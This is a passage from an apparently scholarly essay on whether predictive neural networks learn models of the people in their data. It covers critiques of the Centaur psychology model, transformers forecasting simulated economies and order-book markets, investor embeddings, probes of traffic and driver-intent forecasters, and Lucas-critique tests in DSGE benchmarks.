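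The experiment shows that Centaur can predict well on these tasks without correct instructions, but not that it ignores them, since its predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text. Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026).

### Generating behaviour instead of predicting it

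Binz and colleagues suggest that psychologists could try out new experiments on Centaur before recruiting people. To do this, Centaur has to generate a series of choices itself, with each choice added to the record it uses for the next. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can predict well and still fail at this.

They illustrate the problem with a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 trials. Suppose a participant picks the first option 55 times, notices the change, and then picks the second 45 times. A model that always gives a 95% chance to a repeat of the last choice has an average penalty of only 0.08, compared with 0.69 for guessing, because it is badly wrong just once. But when the model generates its own choices, it switches at random about once every 20 trials,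 regardless of which option is rewarded more often.

Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simulated learner, which keeps an estimate V of each option's value and updates it after every reward r:

V ← V + 0.5 × (r − V).

Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama did. But when it generated its own choices, it responded more weakly to the swap than Llama did, and in some of the 32 runs it never switched. The learner was simulated, but people also reverse their choices within several trials of such a change.

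Prediction and generation can't come apart in a perfect predictor. The probability of a whole series of choices is the product of the probabilities of each choice given the ones before it,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A model whose forecasts were right after every possible history would generate each series as often as people do. Centaur's failures mean that its forecasts are wrong after some histories, probably ones that people seldom produce, such as 30 choices in a row of an option that has stopped giving rewards. These histories hardly affect a score averaged over human records. A model that had learned how rewards change people's choices should still forecast correctly after them, so the failures are good evidence that Centaur has not fully learned this.

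The evidence on a second task conflicts. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and participants then make either one or six free choices. People with six free choices explore more at first because they have time to use what they find. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate choices in this task and found that it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and had a similar tendency to try the less familiar option. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the difference between people with one free choice and people with six, or people's improvement over the six choices.

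The two teams measured different things, and a player who explored at a constant rate could earn the same total as one who explored first and then settled. But that difference would not explain why only one team found human-like exploration. Misuse of the model seems unlikely, because Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for advice on how to use and evaluate it.

Centaur was also tested on a card-sorting task that Psych-101 doesn't include, in which participants have to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and generating similar ones.

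### Memory and reaction times

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady described their tests in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven. Prompts could also make it produce times of 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test.

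The memory result arises because Centaur can look back at any part of its input and copy the digits. A model of human memory could have the digits available and still predict forgetting, just as Maia-2 has information about a threatened knight and still predicts the novice's mistake. Centaur's output, however, contained no sign of forgetting.

Psych-101 includes experiments on memory for digits, so Centaur's training data included people failing at shorter lists. Anyone who concluded from those failures that human memory is limited would expect people to fail at 256 digits too. Centaur evidently didn't learn this limit in a form that carried over to much longer lists.

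In the reaction-time tests, Bowers and colleagues criticise Centaur for following instructions that no person could follow, whereas Liu and Ding criticise it for not following one that anyone could. Both kinds of prompt are very different from those in Psych-101, so these tests are better evidence of how far Centaur's knowledge of people extends than of how it predicts ordinary choices.

### Behaviour without cognition

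In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and thereby rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. They expect Centaur could learn to predict data showing that pattern just as easily as real data, since it can fit almost any statistical regularity.

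This is a strong objection to treating Centaur as a theory, but the trained model may still have learned about real people, even if the same network could have learned about impossible ones. Binz and colleagues found some evidence that Centaur had become specific to humans. In one study, participants had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial player with matched statistics. Like the participants, Centaur predicted the person well (64% accuracy) and the artificial player badly (35%).

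In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) add that Centaur reads and continues stories about participants rather than taking part in the experiments, so all 160 experiments are the same task for it. This counts against the claim that Centaur has a general mind like a person's. Centaur could still be modelling the participant, because continuing the story well may require keeping track of what the participant has learned.

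Many participants saw pictures or had to respond within a time limit, while Centaur received only a written description of the task. In a go/no-go task, for example, people have to press a key quickly for some signals and hold back for others. A description of the signals doesn't recreate the urge to press. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz and colleagues never gave people the text-only versions, so nobody knows whether people would behave the same way in them.

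According to Orr and colleagues, the paper's first draft presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, whereas the published *Nature* article treats it as a step towards a theory that psychologists still have to develop. To show how Centaur might help them develop one, Binz and colleagues used an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure of fit where lower is better.

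The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. Replacing the strict order with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The researchers used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable, but worked out the explanation themselves. The case supports Bowers and colleagues' point that prediction isn't explanation, but it also shows that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation.

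### The two-step task

The two-step task is designed to reveal how people decide. The participant chooses one of two spaceships. The first flies to a red planet 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, and the second does the reverse. On the planet, the participant chooses an alien, who may hand over treasure.

Suppose the first ship makes its rare trip to the blue planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who learns only from rewards, which psychologists call *model-free* learning, tends to choose the first ship again. Someone who plans, or learns in a *model-based* way, tends to switch to the second, which usually goes to the blue planet. A planner values each ship as

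value of ship = Σ P(planet | ship) × value of planet.

If the blue planet is worth 0.8 and the red one 0.4, the first ship is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52 and the second 0.68.

Some people mostly plan, some mostly repeat choices that were rewarded, and others mix the two. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate choices, its runs showed a similar spread, with a cluster at each end. This is some of the better evidence that Centaur represents differences between participants, because if it had learned only how the average participant behaves, most of its runs should have fallen in the middle. To produce both clusters, it has to keep to roughly the same strategy within a run.

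Da Pelo and colleagues reanalysed this published result without running Centaur again. They accept that Centaur matches the human spread but deny that it plans. They argue that it has no explicit mechanism for combining the ships' probabilities with the planets' values, because it calculates each choice in a single pass through the network. They scored its overall cognitive plausibility at 0.42 out of 1, and the score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when they changed the weights of the criteria.

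Their denial is based on Centaur's design, not on its activations. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied also made each prediction in a single pass, yet they contained belief states that nobody had built in. Centaur might likewise have learned to calculate the value of each ship.

Centaur could also match the spread in how people play without estimating what each planet is worth. Suppose a predictor tracks only how often the player repeats the last ship in each run after four kinds of trip: common or rare, with or without treasure. High repetition after every reward looks like model-free learning. Switching after a rare trip with treasure, and staying after one without, looks like planning. These four rates could therefore reproduce both clusters. The version that replaces the spaceships with magic carpets doesn't distinguish these possibilities because its probabilities work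 the same way.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that other language models could match Centaur without special training. They gave five models extra information about the task's rewards and obtained penalties between 0.54 and 0.58 on a sequence of 300 human choices, compared with Centaur's 0.51 in the original study. But the extra information included the reward on the current trial. When they removed it from two of the models, the penalties rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing. So the comparison doesn't show that general language models can predict these choices from a participant's history as well as Centaur does.

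### Comparing Centaur with brain recordings

Binz and colleagues also used the two-step task to compare Centaur with the brain. Using scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices, they ran regressions to predict the activity in each brain region from Centaur's activations. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared, although neither model had been trained on brain data. In a second study, with five people who read sentences in a scanner, Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation and was not significant at any single layer.

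For the two-step task, the predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Binz and colleagues suggest this may simply reflect Centaur's ability to predict which button they would press. Centaur also did better than Llama in the accumbens, where earlier work had found a response to rewards that were better or worse than expected. This response is closer to the decision process, but the transcript reports every reward, so a model that only tracked rewards might also predict some of this activity.

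Da Pelo and colleagues argue that such correlations are too easy to obtain to count as evidence of human-like processing. They had language models write activity levels for 14 brain regions at each choice and obtained high correlations with real scans. However, they had shown the models an example of a typical pattern, which the models could largely repeat. They also compared regions with one another at a single moment, whereas Binz and colleagues took on the harder task of predicting how each region's activity changed from choice to choice.

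Brain recordings can't replace an intervention on Centaur itself. If Centaur plans, researchers should be able to find its estimate of where each spaceship usually goes and reverse it. After the reversal, Centaur should predict that a planner will choose the other ship, but its prediction of which alien the participant will choose on a given planet should stay the same. A predictor with only four tallies would have no such estimate. Binz and colleagues left the study of how Centaur represents and processes information to future work.

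## Markets and traffic: whether forecasts of a crowd contain its members

Chess records and psychology transcripts cover one or two people at a time. Other records, such as a country's total savings or the stream of orders sent to a stock exchange, combine the actions of thousands. A predictor trained on such a record may gain little from representing individuals, because their differences can cancel out in the total.

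### When the average is enough

In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith simulated an economy of households that differed in wealth and in whether they had work. The households' best decisions depended on future wages and interest rates, which depended on how much everyone else saved. Average wealth predicted the economy almost as well as the whole distribution of wealth would have, a result economists call *approximate aggregation*.

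Villa (2026), in *Neural Attention in Heterogeneous-Agent Economies*, describes a simpler economy in which the average is exactly enough. Every household saves

k′ = κRk,

where k is its capital now, k′ its capital in the next period, R the return on capital and κ a share that is the same for everyone. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and R is 1.2. Two households with 10 and 90 units of capital save 6 and 54, while two households with 50 units each save 30 and 30. The total is 60 in both cases, so a forecaster who knows the total gains nothing from knowing who owns what. Krusell and Smith's households follow a more complicated rule, but those that own most of the wealth come close to this one.

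The average stops being enough if each household runs its own business and each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last. If output is the square root of capital, for example, the unequal pair produces about 12.6 units and the equal pair 14.1.

Villa used a transformer to study which parts of a population matter for a forecast. A transformer's attention weights determine how much it draws on each part of its input. In an economy like Krusell and Smith's, Villa sorted the households into 20 groups by wealth and trained the transformer to forecast how the whole distribution would change. Although average wealth was not one of its targets, the total capital implied by its forecasts was almost identical to a forecast from the average alone, with an R² that rounds to 1.00000. The transformer also spread its attention almost evenly over the groups, as it should if moving a dollar from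 one group to another doesn't change the total.

In a second simulated economy, firms could borrow and default. The transformer's input described 1,080 groups of firms, sorted by capital, debt and productivity. The transformer concentrated its attention on groups with a 2% to 95% chance of default, especially those with low or medium productivity, and gave little to firms that were almost certain to default. In a simulated recession, attention shifted towards firms close to default, while a boom of the same size had a much smaller effect.

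Attention weights are an imperfect measure of how much each group affects the forecast. Villa proves that the two match only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that the weights stay fixed when the population changes. In the economy with defaults, the weights changed when Villa moved some firms from one group to another, and that change affected the forecast of firms' debt relative to their capital about as much as the change in the information being weighted did.

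The transformer also received the groups already defined, so these results don't show that a network trained only on national totals would learn to represent firms or households. They do suggest that representing the distribution of wealth would hardly lower the training penalty in the first economy but would lower it in the second, where the same total debt has different consequences depending on which firms owe it. Even then, the network would need only the number of firms of each kind, not a record of any particular firm or what its owners want.

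### Investors and their portfolios

Some financial records do identify the people or organisations involved. Gabaix, Koijen and colleagues (2025), in *Asset Embeddings*, used the US stock holdings of mutual funds, hedge funds and similar investors from 2005 to 2022. They represented each company and each investor by a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and learned both lists from the holdings alone. In the simplest version,

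log of investor i's holding of stock a = λᵢ · xₐ + δᵢ + δₐ + error,

where xₐ is the company's embedding and λᵢ the investor's. The term δᵢ allows for how rich the investor is, and δₐ for how large the company is. To compute λᵢ · xₐ, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.

Suppose the first number in a company's list measures how small it is and the second measures how much debt it has. An investor with the list (2, −1) likes small companies and dislikes debt, so a company with the list (1, 0.5) suits them. The product is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so this investor holds e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as much of the stock as an equally rich investor with the list (0, 0). In practice, the fitting procedure finds the lists that best reproduce the holdings, and nobody chooses what the numbers measure. A film recommendation system can similarly learn from ratings that some viewers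 like romantic vampire films without having a category for them.

Gabaix and colleagues also trained transformers. They wrote each portfolio as a list of stocks from the largest holding to the smallest, hid some of the names, and trained the network to fill them in, which is how developers train some language models on sentences. They compared the various embeddings with standard measures such as a company's profitability and growth:

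| Task | Standard measures | Embeddings learned from holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in companies' valuations explained | 15% | Over 50% with 4 numbers per company, over 70% with 128 |
| Differences in monthly stock returns explained | 5.3% | Up to 7.2% |
| Score for identifying a fund's hidden second-largest holding | Below 20% | Over 60% |

On the last task, random guessing scores 0% and certainty about the right answer scores 100%. If there were 1,000 possible stocks, a score of 60% would mean giving the right stock a typical probability of about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

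The method also works in the other direction. When the researchers listed each company's owners and hid the second largest, a transformer scored between 43% and just over 70%, depending on the length of the embeddings. Investors with similar embeddings also had similar strategies. Of the nine funds closest to one that buys small, cheap companies, eight had "small cap value" in their names, and the ninth described its strategy that way. The network's input contained only the funds' holdings, not their names.

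An investor embedding therefore summarises something real and fairly specific about an investor. According to Gabaix and colleagues, it represents the investor's preferences relative to other investors'. Suppose everyone becomes equally keener on small companies. Every share already has an owner, so they can't all buy more. The prices of small companies rise instead, and if investors are equally sensitive to price, each still owns the same fraction of every company. The embeddings stay the same even though everyone's preferences have changed. Measuring absolute preferences requires a structural model and an outside source of variation in prices.

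Holdings also don't show the reasons for a preference. A fund that owns no tobacco shares may expect them to do badly, or its rules may forbid them. Gabaix and colleagues tried both readings. One version of their method treated a missing stock as uninformative, as if the fund's rules had excluded it, while another treated it as a sign of a negative view. The second version predicted valuations best among the simpler methods, but its success doesn't show why any particular fund avoided a stock. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which different combinations of wants and constraints produce the same behaviour.

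As in the work on individual chess players, the researchers gave the method data showing who made each choice. A predictor trained on anonymous trades doesn't have that information.

### Placing orders in a simulated market

Public records of a stock exchange's activity usually don't reveal who placed each order. They consist of messages that add an order to buy or sell at a stated price, cancel an order, or report a trade. The orders still waiting at any moment make up the *limit order book*. A network trained to predict the next piece of each message can simulate a market by generating new messages one after another.

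Researchers can test whether such a network has learned how traders react by placing orders in the simulated market. Large investors usually split a purchase into many small orders, because buying pushes the price up. In real markets, the average price change approximately follows a square-root law,

price change = σ × Y × (Q/V)^0.5,

where Q is the size of the whole purchase, V the stock's daily trading volume, σ its daily volatility and Y a constant of about 0.5. If the volatility is 2%, buying 1% of the daily volume raises the price by about 0.1%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.2%. Four times the purchase has only twice the effect, because other traders make new offers as the buyer uses up the old ones. When the buying stops, the price gives back about a third of the increase within one or two times the duration of the purchase, and about half by ten times the duration.

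*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five networks reproduce this pattern. The networks had 55 to 120 million parameters and were trained only to predict the next item in four years of messages about eight stocks. The researchers gave each network real messages from the following month, then inserted 100 purchases of typical size and had the network generate about 120 to 730 messages after each one. The inserted orders made up about 10% of the orders that took up existing offers. The researchers repeated the experiment with sales and took half the difference between the two price changes, which removes any drift unrelated to the orders. They ran each version 1,024 times over 20 trading days.

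A purchase in this experiment removes the cheapest offers from the book, which raises the price even if the network doesn't react. Nigmatulin and colleagues therefore ran every experiment a second time "blind". The simulator still carried out the inserted orders, but it left them and their effects on the book out of the network's input, so the network generated messages as if nobody had placed them. The price change in the blind run comes from the mechanics of the book alone, and any further change in the normal run comes from the network's learned reaction.

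All five networks reacted on all five stocks:

| Stock | Exponent | Amplitude Y | Price change compared with the blind run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 | 5–26 times |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19 | 8–23 times |
| Google | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 | 3–26 times |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 | 9–18 times |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 | 13–38 times |
| Real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | |

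Most of the price change therefore came from the messages that the networks generated in response. But the reaction grew too steeply with the size of the purchase. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and every 95% interval excluded 0.5. Quadrupling the purchase multiplies the effect by 2.4 with an exponent of 0.63, and by 5.4 with an exponent of 1.21. The reaction was also far too strong, especially for Electronic Arts, the only one of these stocks not in the training data.

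The method seems reliable. When Nigmatulin and colleagues replayed real messages that could not respond to the inserted orders, they found no relation between size and price. When they added an artificial relation with a known exponent, they slightly underestimated the exponent, so the networks' true exponents may be even further from 0.5.

The networks also showed no credible price recovery on any stock. In a separate test, the researchers inserted ten orders and then ran the simulation for ten times as long without inserting more. With four of the five networks, AMD's price ended higher than it was when the insertions stopped. With the fifth, it fell to 88% of its peak, but this network's prices also drifted a long way without any inserted orders, so the fall isn't evidence of a recovery.

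Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the networks' short memory. To bring a price back down, a network needs information about the price before the purchase. On AMD, the 100 orders were spread over about 40,000 messages. Three of the networks had a context of 500 messages and the other two had 4,000. The two with the longer context did no better, but even 4,000 messages cover only a tenth of the purchase.

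The networks may also have treated the inserted orders like ordinary ones. People who buy heavily often have a reason, such as good news that will lead others to buy too, so a run of purchases in the training data may predict a lasting rise. The inserted orders had no such reason behind them, but nothing in the networks' input showed this. Karvonen's chess network made a similar error when it treated random moves as the work of weak players. Such an error can't be the whole explanation, though, because the square-root law comes from orders that investors had reasons to place.

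The errors would be easy to miss without an intervention. Nigmatulin and colleagues also measured how closely each network's ordinary output resembled real messages. For Microsoft, networks with more realistic output tended to have less realistic exponents, although with only five networks this could be chance.

The experiments used only one month of data from one exchange, with one order size and one rate of buying, and the exponent depends on these choices.

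### Realistic reactions without reasoning traders

Even if a network reproduced the square-root law and the recovery, that would not show that it had a model of traders. Economists have long studied *zero-intelligence* models, in which traders have no aims or expectations. *Modeling metaorder impact with a Non-Markovian Zero Intelligence model* (Ravagnani and Lillo, 2025) describes a standard one, in which new offers, cancellations and trades arrive at random at fixed average rates, and buying and selling are equally likely. This standard model has only four parameters, but it reproduces the typical gap between the best buying and selling prices fairly well.

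It fails on large purchases. Each trade moves the price by a fixed average amount k and nothing pushes it back, so

price change = k × number of orders.

Ravagnani and Lillo fitted the model to one day of trading in Tesla shares in 2015 and found that k was about 5 cents. A hundred buy orders would therefore raise the price by about $5, and the price would stay there after the buying stopped. The exponent in this model is 1, close to the exponents of several of the neural networks.

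Ravagnani and Lillo then made one change to the model. The chance that a new offer is an offer to sell now depends on how much the price has risen recently, with older price changes counting for less. With this change, the price rises more and more slowly during the purchase and partly falls back afterwards, as in real markets.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each purchase pushes the price up by 5 cents and that new offers to sell push it down by 20% of the recent rise. The recent rise is the sum of past price changes, with each change counting half as much after every step. Over four purchases, the price rises by 5, 4, 3.7 and 3.6 cents, a total of 16.3. When the buying stops, the offers to sell continue for a while, and the price falls by about 2 cents before it settles.

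Ravagnani and Lillo interpret the added rule as the behaviour of long-term investors who have a selling price in mind, so the rule captures something about how people behave. But the model contains no investors, only a probability that depends on past prices. A neural network could learn the same dependence and react correctly to large orders without representing anyone's reasons for selling.

The benchmark results complicate this slightly, because Nigmatulin and colleagues tested the same model and found no measurable relation between purchase size and price. They fitted its basic rates to each stock but left the strength and speed of the added reaction at default values, so the model may have been badly tuned. They also tested a *queue-reactive* model, in which the rate of new orders depends only on the offers currently in the book. On AMD, its exponent was 0.72, closer to the real value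 than those of four of the five neural networks, but its reaction was less than a fifth as strong as in real markets.

A sharper test of whether a network models traders would keep the inserted orders the same and change the evidence about who placed them. For example, the preceding messages could suggest either an investor acting on news or a fund forced to sell because its clients are withdrawing money. The fund's sales reveal less about the company's value, so the price should recover more after them. A network that had learned only one average reaction would respond the same way to both sellers.

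### What motion forecasters encode

Traffic recordings also contain many people at once, but each road user can be followed separately. Developers of self-driving cars train networks to predict where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be several seconds later. Knowing what each person intends to do could improve these forecasts.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) examined three such networks. They fitted linear probes to classify each road user by type, speed, acceleration and direction of turn. The probes were mostly accurate. In one network, for example, they assigned about 94% of road users in a Waymo dataset to the right speed category.

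The probes' success is unsurprising, because the networks' input already includes each road user's recent speed and acceleration. Taş and Wagner's main results also don't include an untrained network for comparison. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a better control, measuring how much better a probe predicts other vehicles' future movements from a driving network's activations than from the raw input.

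Taş and Wagner's interventions provide stronger evidence. They subtracted the activations for slow road users from those for fast ones, found the main direction of the difference, and added it to the network's activations during forecasting. Varying the sign and size of this addition raised or lowered the predicted speeds by up to about 50%. In one example, a higher speed also changed the predicted route so that it still followed the lanes. They then altered the test data so that everyone moved at about half their real future speed. Adjusting the activations towards lower speeds reduced the average error of the network's best forecast on this data from 3.27 metres to 1.17 metres.

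So the networks use the information that the probes found, but that information is about movement. Even the type of road user, which looks like an exception, may be closely tied to movement. The direction that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles was only 11 degrees from the direction for speed and 7 degrees from the direction for acceleration, whereas two unrelated directions in these networks would usually be close to 90 degrees apart. Pushing the activations from "pedestrian" towards "vehicle" may therefore do little more than make the predicted movement faster.

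### Intentions and manoeuvres not yet begun

Engineers often describe their forecasts as predictions of intent, but they define the word in different ways. In both *BLInD* (2026) and *LAP* (2025), it refers to where the car goes. *BLInD* treats a driver's intent as a probability distribution over the car's path in the next two seconds. *LAP* had no labels for drivers' intentions, so it sorted 100,000 recorded paths into ten groups by shape and called the groups intent categories.

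A driver who wants to move into the left lane but finds it full keeps going straight, and by these definitions intended to go straight. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) separates intention from movement by treating intention as a hidden state (stay in the lane, move left or move right). The model updates the probability of each intention after every observation, and could in principle keep assigning a high probability to moving left while the driver is blocked. But its designers built in the three intentions, which leaves open whether a network trained only to forecast movement would form such a state.

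A fairer test of intention is to predict an action the driver has not yet started. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMotion*, tried this with recordings of drivers' bodies instead of their cars' paths. Their dataset contains 393 hours of movement by 360 drivers, reduced to the positions of points on the face, hands and body. They trained networks to predict the next four seconds of a driver's movements from the previous eight. They then fitted a linear probe to one network's activations to predict whether the driver would begin a particular manoeuvre within the next two seconds. They used the car's speed, steering and braking only to identify when manoeuvres began, not as input.

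Because manoeuvres are rare, Wang and colleagues measured the probe by average precision, which is roughly the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds. A probe that guessed at random would have an average precision equal to the share of recordings in which the manoeuvre followed.

| Manoeuvre | How often it followed | Average precision | Compared with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
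| Hard braking | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.9 times |
| Left turn | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8 times |
| Slowing down | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.9 times |
| Right turn | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.8 times |
| Speeding up | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.5 times |
| Lane change, left or right | 0.4% each | 0.5% and 0.8% | Not clearly better |

Drivers' bodies therefore contain some evidence of what they are about to do, although most alarms based on it would be false. The failure with lane changes is disappointing, since a lane change is usually a deliberate choice that a driver prepares for by checking the mirrors. The probe predicted hard braking best, but drivers often brake hard in response to something on the road, so the probe may have partly detected reactions to hazards rather than plans.

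Wang and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch to predict the manoeuvres directly from the same body movements, and it did about as well as the probe. The forecasting network evidently preserved the warning signs in its input, but learning to forecast did not make them noticeably easier to find.

A second probe calls for similar caution. Wang and colleagues used it to predict whether a driver's head, torso and arms would stay still, move a little or move a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.52 and 0.58, while assuming that each part of the body would keep moving as much as it had in the previous eight seconds scored between 0.59 and 0.65. The probe did far better than most of the network's own forecasts, so comparing it only with them would suggest that the network contains information its forecasts leave out.

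## Whether learned predictors survive a change of regime

If Lucas was right, a model fitted under one policy regime should forecast badly under another whenever people change their decision rules. This is hard to test cleanly with historical data, because governments seldom change one policy at a time and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have therefore turned to simulated economies, where they know the correct answer, and to field experiments, where the new policy is assigned at random.

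### Why a forecast might survive

A forecast can stay accurate after a regime change even if the predictor has no model of the people involved. The change may be too mild to matter, as when the wheat board lowers ρ only from 0.9 to 0.85. Or the training data may include regimes on either side of the new one, so the predictor can interpolate between them.

Suppose that the farmers grow apples instead of wheat. A new tree bears fruit for many years, so they care about all future prices, with each year counting 5% less than the one before. If they plant one extra field for every dollar by which these discounted prices exceed the normal level, the number of extra fields per dollar of this year's price is

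slope = 0.95ρ + (0.95ρ)² + (0.95ρ)³ + … = 0.95ρ / (1 − 0.95ρ).

A predictor has records from two regimes, with ρ at 0.80 and 0.90, and draws a straight line through the two slopes:

| ρ | True slope | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (in the records) | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.85 | 4.19 | 4.53 |
| 0.90 (in the records) | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| 0.98 | 13.49 | 8.08 |

The straight line is 8% too high at 0.85, an error that noisy data could easily hide, and 40% too low at 0.98. A predictor that calculated what future prices are worth to the farmers would be right at both values, so a test at 0.98 would distinguish it from the line, but a test at 0.85 hardly could. A neural network can fit curves as well as lines, and records from more regimes would improve its interpolation, but its training would not determine what it predicts at 0.98.

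### A transformer in a New Keynesian economy

Some researchers expect larger models and more data to overcome Lucas's problem. In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, the economists Gupta and Imas describe an experiment and conclude that a model may be able to learn structure from data instead of economists having to assume it. *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, an online essay responding to the experiment, draws a parallel with chess, where programs that searched deeper beat programs full of grandmasters' rules of thumb.

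Gupta and Imas simulated a New Keynesian economy, the standard textbook model of monetary policy. In it, households and firms look ahead, firms can't adjust prices freely, and the central bank sets interest rates by a rule. They trained a transformer on the simulated data, then tested it on parameter settings absent from the training data. Over 50 periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate nearly matched the true values, although it slightly underestimated the most extreme movements.

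In a more demanding test, Gupta and Imas applied a single shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, and compared the predicted effects with the true ones. The transformer usually got the direction of the first effect right and its size roughly right. After that its predictions oscillated too much, sometimes changing sign when the true effect did not. Gupta and Imas take this as evidence that the transformer had not fully learned the state of the economy. A linear model that forecast each variable from past values had squared forecast errors about ten times as large as the transformer's, and it greatly exaggerated the initial effects of shocks.

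This comparison was unfair to the linear model, as Gupta and Imas acknowledged after readers commented. The transformer's input included the economy's parameters and the shocks. In the apple example, including the parameters would mean giving the predictor the new ρ. It would still have to learn how the slope depends on ρ, which isn't trivial, but it wouldn't have to detect that the rule had changed. It also wouldn't have to forecast the shocks, which by definition nobody can predict from the past.

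They therefore trained a second transformer that received only the economy's observed variables. Its forecasts had substantially smaller errors than those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from a series of observations. If the economy is linear and its shocks are normally distributed, no method can beat a Kalman filter that uses the correct equations. The filter must therefore have had the wrong equations for at least some of the data, perhaps because it used one set for several regimes. The transformer may have done better by inferring the regime from recent history, much as the language models that Balcells and colleagues studied inferred hidden states from long strings of letters.

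That would be an advance on the models Lucas criticised, which economists had to keep refitting. But like the forecaster who tracks a drifting slope, the transformer needs some data from the new regime first, so it can't help a central bank that hasn't yet adopted the rule. For this second version, Gupta and Imas report forecast errors but no responses to single shocks, so it isn't clear whether the oscillations remained.

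They limit their claims to "nearby" policy shifts within one type of economy. Interpolation could explain that much success. They are also pessimistic about extracting the economy's true workings from the network, and cite Vafa's work as a reason.

### Unfamiliar states and changed decisions

A New Keynesian economy is an example of a *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, a structural model of a whole economy in which households and firms plan ahead, random shocks disturb their plans, and prices adjust until everyone's decisions are compatible. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) built a benchmark, DSGE-Gym, from eight such models. A network receives the economy's current variables and the upcoming shocks, and predicts the variables' values in the next period.

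Xu trained each network in two ways. The narrow training data contained 5,000 periods under one policy regime with shocks of normal size. The wide data also contained 5,000 periods, but spread them over shocks of up to five times the normal size and four other regimes. Xu then tested the networks on 1,000 periods under a changed rule. The transformer's errors, measured in the variables' normal standard deviations, were:

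| Change of rule | Narrow training | Wide training |
|---|---|---|
| Government spends more (the basic economy) | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Taxes react more strongly to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Interest rates in two countries react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment benefits rise | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate policy tightens | 6.91 | 0.31 |
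| Starting a firm becomes cheaper | 15.11 | 0.30 |

The improvement in the first row and the last three doesn't answer the Lucas critique, because the four extra regimes in the wide data included the one that Xu used for the test. The results show what a network gains from varied data but, as Xu says explicitly, not that it can extrapolate to an unseen regime. The benchmark includes a version that withholds the test regime from training, but Xu leaves that experiment to a later paper.

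The large errors after narrow training are also weaker support for Lucas than they appear. In the basic economy, government spending normally stays within about 5% of its average. The new rule raises that average by 25%, which is about ten standard deviations with Xu's settings. The network was therefore predicting far outside its training data, whether or not anyone's decision rule had changed. When Xu kept the old rule and made the shocks five times larger, the same transformer did even worse, with an error of 3.82.

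In the three economies with small errors, the new rule kept the economy close to familiar states, for example by holding inflation nearer to its target. Households and firms still had reason to change their decision rules, so these cases come closer to isolating the effect Lucas described. After the central bank became stricter, the five methods Xu tried, from linear regression to the transformer, all had errors between 0.19 and 0.21, compared with at most about 0.08 on data from the familiar regime. One would expect this if every method had learned the old relations well and those relations had then changed, so Lucas's effect is probably visible here, though modest.

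Success after wide training did not require a model of anyone's decisions either. In the basic economy, the most accurate method was linear regression, whose error fell from 0.69 to 0.02. It had no memory of earlier periods and applied the same weights in every regime, so it could not have detected the new rule and changed how it modelled people's responses. It could do well partly because its input included households' current consumption and investment, which already reflected the new rule. Most of the improvement must have come from training data that covered the right range of values.

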